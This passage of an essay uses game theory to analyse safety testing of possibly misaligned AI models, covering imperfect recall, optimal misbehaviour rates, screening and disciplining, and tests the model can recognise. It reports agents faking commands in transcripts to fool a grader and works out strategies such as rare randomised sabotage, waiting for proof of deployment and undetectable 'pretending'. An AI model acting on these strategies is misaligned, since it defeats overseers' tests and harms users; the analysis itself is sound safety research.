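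These agents knew that ExploitGym was a test and, as far as their reasoning shows, that Hugging Face was not part of it, so better information about what was real would not have stopped them. They worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so most of the attack was an attempt to get around something that didn't exist.

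The agents' belief in this check should worry anyone who hopes to deter models with honeypots. The threshold L/(L + B) assumes that a model which expects scrutiny can only take the risk or hold back, but the agents tampered with the evidence instead. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, so that the record showed one action while the computer carried out another.

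## What the tester gains if the model cannot tell

Agents that fake their own records can defeat a test even if they never recognise it. But suppose the tester has solved every problem so far, so that the model can't distinguish tests from deployment, can't tamper with the results and doesn't remember earlier episodes. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others do, gives fairly exact answers about how much the tester gains.

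### The absent-minded driver

In game theory, a player has *imperfect recall* if it loses information it once had. In the extreme case, absent-mindedness, the player can't tell whether it has already faced the decision in front of it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) illustrates this with a man driving home from a bar at midnight. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

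If the driver plans to exit, he takes the first exit and gets 0, and if he plans to continue, he gets 1. He can't plan to continue once and then exit, but he can toss a coin at each exit. He then gets home a quarter of the time and reaches the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. If he exits with probability p, his average is 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which is highest, at 4/3, when p = 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a player can gain from randomising at each decision only if the player is absent-minded.

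A misaligned model facing a safety test is in a position like the driver's. The first exit is the test, where misbehaviour leads to rejection. The second is deployment, where misbehaviour gets the model what it wants. The motel is a deployment in which the model behaves. Piccione and Rubinstein note that imperfect recall also describes an organisation whose agents act separately on the same instructions, so it doesn't have to involve forgetting. A company can impose it on a model in much the same way by running a fresh copy for each episode.

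Suppose the driver decided at the bar to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2, twice as much as his plan. He now wants to change his mind, although he has learned nothing new. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver faces different considerations at the bar and on the road, but that this involves no inconsistency.

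The conflict disappears if the driver treats what he would do at the other exit as fixed. Under the best plan, 60% of the exits he reaches are first exits. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The testing results below mostly assume a model that keeps to its best plan in this way.

### A thousand tests and ten thousand uses

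The coding assistant of Kovařík and colleagues takes 1,000 tests, and the company releases it for 10,000 uses only if it plants no security hole in any of them. A misaligned assistant now chooses how often to plant holes, instead of doing so at a fixed rate of 1%. Planting a hole in deployment is worth 1 to it, writing secure code there is worth u, and non-release is worth 0. Because it can't tell episodes apart, it has to use the same probability of misbehaving, p, in all of them. Its expected payoff is

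(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000 × [p + (1 − p)u]

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the rest is what it gains after release. A higher p usually makes release more valuable but less likely. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best rate:

p = 1 − (1,000/1,001) × 1/(1 − u)

If the result is negative, the assistant does best by never misbehaving. With one test instead of 1,000 and u = 1/4, the same formula gives 1/3, the driver's answer.

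An assistant that values secure code no more than non-release has u = 0, so it misbehaves in one episode in 1,001. It passes 37% of the time and then plants about 10 holes. Small changes in u make a large difference:

| Value of behaving (u) | Best rate of misbehaviour | Chance of passing | Harms after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 1 in 92 | 0.002% | 109 |
| −0.001 | 1 in 500 | 14% | 20 |
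| 0 | 1 in 1,001 | 37% | 10 |
| 0.0005 | about 1 in 2,000 | 61% | 5 |
| 0.001 or more | never | 100% | 0 |

If an assistant that always behaves raises p slightly, it gains 1 − u for each extra misbehaviour, but its chance of release falls by 1,000 times the increase in p, and release is worth u per use. Misbehaving leaves it worse off once 1,000u exceeds 1 − u, which happens when u is above 1/1,001. An assistant that gets even 0.1% as much from honest work as from sabotage would therefore behave throughout its deployment, although its aims would be as bad as before.

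The tester doesn't know u, but can calculate a limit that doesn't depend on it. Before testing starts, the expected number of harms is 10,000 × p × (1 − p)^1,000. Its maximum is 3.7, when p is 1/1,001. Without tests, the assistant could misbehave 10,000 times.

In general, the limit is about 0.37 times the number of uses divided by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a million uses raise it to about 370, and the company would need 100,000 tests to bring it back down to 3.7. Extra tests reduce the harm an indifferent assistant does after passing, but they don't make it more likely to fail, because it misbehaves less often to match and still passes about 37% of the time.

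### Screening and disciplining

The tests catch some misaligned models and make the rest behave better. Chen and colleagues call these the *screening* and *disciplining* effects and work out the limits of each. In their setup, the tester decides whether to release an AI for a single task, where the AI can take a good or a bad action.

| Outcome | Value to the tester | Value to a misaligned model |
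|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Good action in deployment | G | −1 |
| Bad action in deployment | −1 | R |

An aligned model has the same payoffs as the tester. The misaligned model is a worst case, since it would rather not be released than do what the tester wants. If the tester runs N tests and insists on a clean record, the model's best policy is to take the good action with probability

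N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

This is the coding assistant's formula with u = −1/R.

When R is 1, a model facing one test behaves with probability 25%, which is also its chance of passing. With ten tests, it behaves with probability 45% in each episode, but its chance of passing all ten is only about one in 2,700. Adding tests makes it behave more often, but never more than half the time, because release would then be worth less to it than rejection. A long enough series of tests is therefore almost certain to catch it, so the tester does nearly as well as someone who could see directly which models were misaligned.

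Sometimes the tester can do even better by releasing a misaligned model. The tester gains from release if the model behaves well more than 1/(G + 1) of the time, and the model gains if it behaves well less than R/(R + 1) of the time. Both can gain if R × G is greater than 1. For example, with G = 1 and R = 9, both gain if the model behaves well between 50% and 90% of the time.

The tester can then promise to release any model that behaves well in at least 89% of a long series of tests. A misaligned model will behave well slightly more often than that, and will do the same in deployment because it can't tell deployment from a test. Releasing it is worth about 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78 to the tester, while rejecting it is worth nothing. As the number of tests grows, the tester can raise the cutoff towards 90%. If half of all models are misaligned, the tester's average payoff approaches 0.9, compared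 with 0.5 for perfect detection.

This trade-off might be sensible for routine work in which people can correct one bad result in ten, but it makes little sense when the harm could be catastrophic. If a bad action does a million times as much harm as a good action does good, the model is worth releasing only if it misbehaves in fewer than about one case in a million.

A model is easier to handle if it would rather be released and behave well than not be released. Chen and colleagues show that the tester can make such a model behave every time, and that one test is enough if the good action is worth at least half as much to the model as the bad one. All of this depends on the model caring whether it is itself released. They note that testing may restrain a model less if it expects the tester to replace it with another that has similar aims.

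### When the model has clues

A tester can rarely hide every sign that the model is being tested. But Chen and colleagues prove that a long series of tests still catches a misaligned model if each signal the model might receive has a probability above some fixed ε in every test (full support).

To see why, suppose again that the tester insists on a clean record. The model chooses how often to behave after each signal. If it behaved with probability above R/(R + 1) after every signal, release would be worth less to it than rejection. So after at least one signal, it must misbehave with probability 1/(R + 1) or more. Each test produces that signal with probability above ε, so each test catches the model with probability above ε/(R + 1). Over enough tests, the model is almost certain to fail.

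This holds however informative the signals are, even if they help the model coordinate its behaviour across episodes. But the number of tests needed can be very large. With R = 9 and no clues, 35 tests reduce the model's chance of passing to below 1%. With clues and an ε of one in 1,000, the proof guarantees this only after about 46,000 tests. The proof guarantees nothing about an indifferent model, which can make its misbehaviour arbitrarily rare.

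Without full support, extra tests may achieve nothing. Chen and colleagues show this with the smoking-gun model, which they call "truth-or-nothing". A misaligned AI behaves when it has proof of a test and misbehaves when it has proof of deployment. If it also behaves whenever it has no proof, it passes every test. If a fraction q of deployments contain proof, and the AI gains R when it misbehaves in deployment and loses 1 when it behaves there, release is worth qR − (1 − q) to it. This is positive if q is greater than 1/(R + 1), which is 10% when R = 9.

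Now suppose 20% of deployments contain proof that they are real, while tests never do. If the tester runs four tests, the AI's best strategy is to behave 90% of the time when it has no proof, so the tests catch it 34% of the time. If the tester runs eight or more, the AI's best strategy is to behave whenever it has no proof. It then passes every test and misbehaves only in the 20% of deployments that it recognises, so the additional tests have reduced the tester's chance of catching it from 34% to zero. By contrast, if only 5% of deployments contained proof, waiting for proof would not be the AI's best strategy, and 100 tests would catch it more than 99% of the time.

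The more an AI values misbehaviour, the less often it needs to get proof that it is in real use to make waiting for that proof worthwhile. If it values misbehaviour a million times as much as it dislikes behaving, proof in slightly more than one deployment in a million is enough.

Recognisable tests do less damage than recognisable deployments. Suppose 90% of tests contain proof that they are tests, deployment never contains proof, and R is again 9. With ten tests, the AI's best policy is to misbehave whenever it has no proof, and it passes 35% of the time. With 1,000 tests, even its best policy passes only about one time in 63,000. The tester can therefore make up for recognisable tests by running more tests, which doesn't help when the AI can recognise deployment.

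### Promises the tester has to keep

So far the tester has announced a rule and followed it. Chen and colleagues also consider a tester who can abandon the rule after announcing it. Screening still works, because the tester doesn't want to release a model that a test has exposed as misaligned.

Disciplining is more fragile. In the example with G = 1 and R = 9, a model that behaves 88% of the time is worth releasing despite missing the 89% cutoff. A tester who is free to release it will, and a model that foresees this has no reason to behave. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the misaligned model behaves exactly half the time and the tester gains nothing by releasing it. The tester's average payoff is then no higher than with perfect detection.

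A tester can also create uncertainty without taking away the model's memory, by choosing the number of tests at random. For example, the tester could draw a number from 0 to 99, run that many tests, and release the model if it behaved in all of them. The misaligned model in Chen and colleagues' worst case does best by misbehaving immediately, because waiting only adds the risk that it will behave in deployment. Its first episode is real only if the tester drew zero, so the tester catches it 99% of the time.

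But if the number is zero, the tester has to release a model without testing it. A tester who thinks the model is probably misaligned would rather break the rule and run some tests. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of testing is worthless unless something binds the tester to the rule. After the largest possible number of tests, the model can be certain that the next episode is real, and a misaligned model will misbehave. The tester will therefore release the model at that point only if they are willing to release it without any tests. If they aren't, the final stage never happens, so the stage before it becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies back to the start.

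A model that would rather be deployed and behave than not be released is again an exception. The tester can leave the number of tests unlimited and release the model with the same small probability after each one, so the model never reaches an episode that it can be sure is real. If behaving is worth 1% as much to the model as misbehaving, any chance of release below 1% per episode will make it behave every time, and the tester has no reason to depart from this release rule.

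Even a promise to reject any model that fails a test may be hard to keep. A later version of the essay on deployment awareness, *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, says that one warning would be enough to prevent release only in a saner world, without races between AI companies. Testers also have a good reason to forgive failures, because honest models make mistakes. An honest model with an error rate of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 tests.

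If the company allows one failure in 1,000 tests, however, the limit on expected harms more than doubles, from 3.7 to 8.4. The indifferent assistant's best rate of misbehaviour rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and at that rate it passes 52% of the time.

The tester might also use the results to decide how much to let a model do. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study this possibility in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, again with a tester who commits to a rule in advance. In their framework, a model can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more. If more capable models are also better aligned, the tester in a simple version of the framework can do as well as if they knew each model's abilities and aims. If more capable models are worse aligned, testing doesn't help, and the tester should give every model the same permissions.

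### Misbehaviour too rare for the tests

The coding assistant gains from every hole it plants, so it has a reason to misbehave fairly often. Other models might need to succeed only once. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, such a model does best to misbehave in about one episode in 4,200, which gives it a 72% chance of passing the tests and misbehaving at least once in deployment. With the same number of tests and a million uses, its best rate is about one in 145,000, and its chance of success is 99%. The tester would need ten tests for every use to keep that chance down to 3.5%.

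The same calculation applies if the company withdraws the model as soon as it misbehaves in deployment. The limit on expected harms over 10,000 uses then falls from 3.7 to 0.72. This is a large improvement if each harm is minor, but withdrawal comes too late to prevent the first harm, which could be a catastrophe.

*Deployment Awareness* gives the example of a model that misbehaves, on average, once in 10,000 uses. Such a model has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but it would misbehave about 100 times in every million uses. The tester would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave.

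It is doubtful that a model could carry out such a policy unnoticed. Separate copies would have to settle on the same low rate and keep to it, and a monitor might read the plan in their reasoning. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) reports that leading models can act at very low rates when instructed to, but that they currently need to reason explicitly in writing, which a monitor could catch. The later essay acknowledges the difficulty but argues that it is only slightly reassuring, because people's failure to see how a model could do something is weak evidence that it can't.

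A model's written reasoning could also be hard for a monitor to interpret. In the comments on that essay, Schoen suggests that developers probably don't want models to reason at all about where they are in the sequence of tests and deployment. A model might do so for an ordinary reason or in pursuit of a bad goal, and its reasoning would look much the same either way. Schoen doesn't expect any solution to last indefinitely. A reply points out that even an aligned model will start thinking about oversight once it begins to interfere with the model's work.

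Rare misbehaviour can also survive testing without any plan to evade it. Suppose a company has many candidate models, a third of which misbehave in one episode in 100, a third in one in 1,000 and a third in one in 10,000. After 1,000 tests of each model, almost none of the first group pass, and 71% of the models that pass belong to the third group. Kovařík and colleagues mention a similar process in farming, in which weeds evolve to look like crops because farmers pull up the ones they recognise.

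For some rare behaviours, testers can learn more from the same number of questions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the probability that each question will produce a particular bad response, even if no such response has yet appeared. The highest probabilities they observe grow predictably with the number of questions, which let them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Such forecasts are less useful if the danger arises only in an unusual situation unlike any in the sample.

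### Harm that the tester doesn't recognise

All these calculations assume that the tester notices every misbehaviour in a test. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a third option, "pretend", in which the model serves its own aims as well as it can while looking to the tester exactly as if it were behaving well. A misaligned model gains more from pretending than from behaving well, though less than from misbehaving openly, so it never has a reason to behave well.

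The value of pretending now replaces u in the coding assistant's formula. If it is more than 1/1,001 of the value of open misbehaviour, the assistant pretends in every episode, so it passes all the tests and does hidden harm in all 10,000 uses. Before this change, testing produced perfect behaviour above the same threshold.

If pretending is worth 1% as much to the assistant as planting an obvious hole, pretending in 10,000 uses is worth as much as planting 100 obvious holes. The indifferent assistant could expect to plant only about ten, and only if it passed the tests. More tests would not help, because the tester would see nothing wrong in any of them. The tester needs a better way to recognise harm, such as reviewing the code more carefully.

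Chen and colleagues conclude that their scheme suits tasks that testers can simulate and judge reliably, and whose results matter to the model only in deployment. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is easy to judge, but work that involves long-term planning is much harder. They suspect that more valuable tasks may be harder to simulate and judge.

### Models without a consistent plan

Disciplining works only on a model that prefers to be released, has a roughly accurate picture of the testing process and acts consistently on it. Current models may not meet these conditions. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an AI's "preferences" can be understood as shorthand for coherent choices, and they expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent.

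Even a coherent model might be unable to find its best plan. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding the best strategy under imperfect recall is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. A popular commercial solver failed on all but tiny examples. Other methods quickly found strategies that no small change would improve, but these may fall short of the best. This difficulty gives the tester little protection in simple cases like the coding assistant's, where the best rate takes one line to calculate.

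Inconsistency doesn't necessarily make a model safer either. If the absent-minded driver reconsiders his plan at each exit and assumes he will do the same at the other, the only plan he won't want to change is to exit with probability 5/9. A model that reasoned this way and faced one test would fail it 56% of the time instead of 33%, but its chance of passing and then misbehaving in deployment would rise from 22% to 25%.

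The limit of 3.7 expected harms rests on a much weaker assumption about the model, that its behaviour depends only on what it observes in each episode. It doesn't matter whether the model is scheming, following a habit or playing along with what it believes is a game. If tests are perfectly indistinguishable from deployment, such a model misbehaves at the same average rate in both.

The limit holds only if the tests are independent. If the tester writes 20 scenarios and changes the names to make 50 versions of each, the model may treat all 50 alike. Finding no harms in these 1,000 tests could then be little stronger evidence than finding none in 20, for which the limit is about 180 harms in 10,000 uses.
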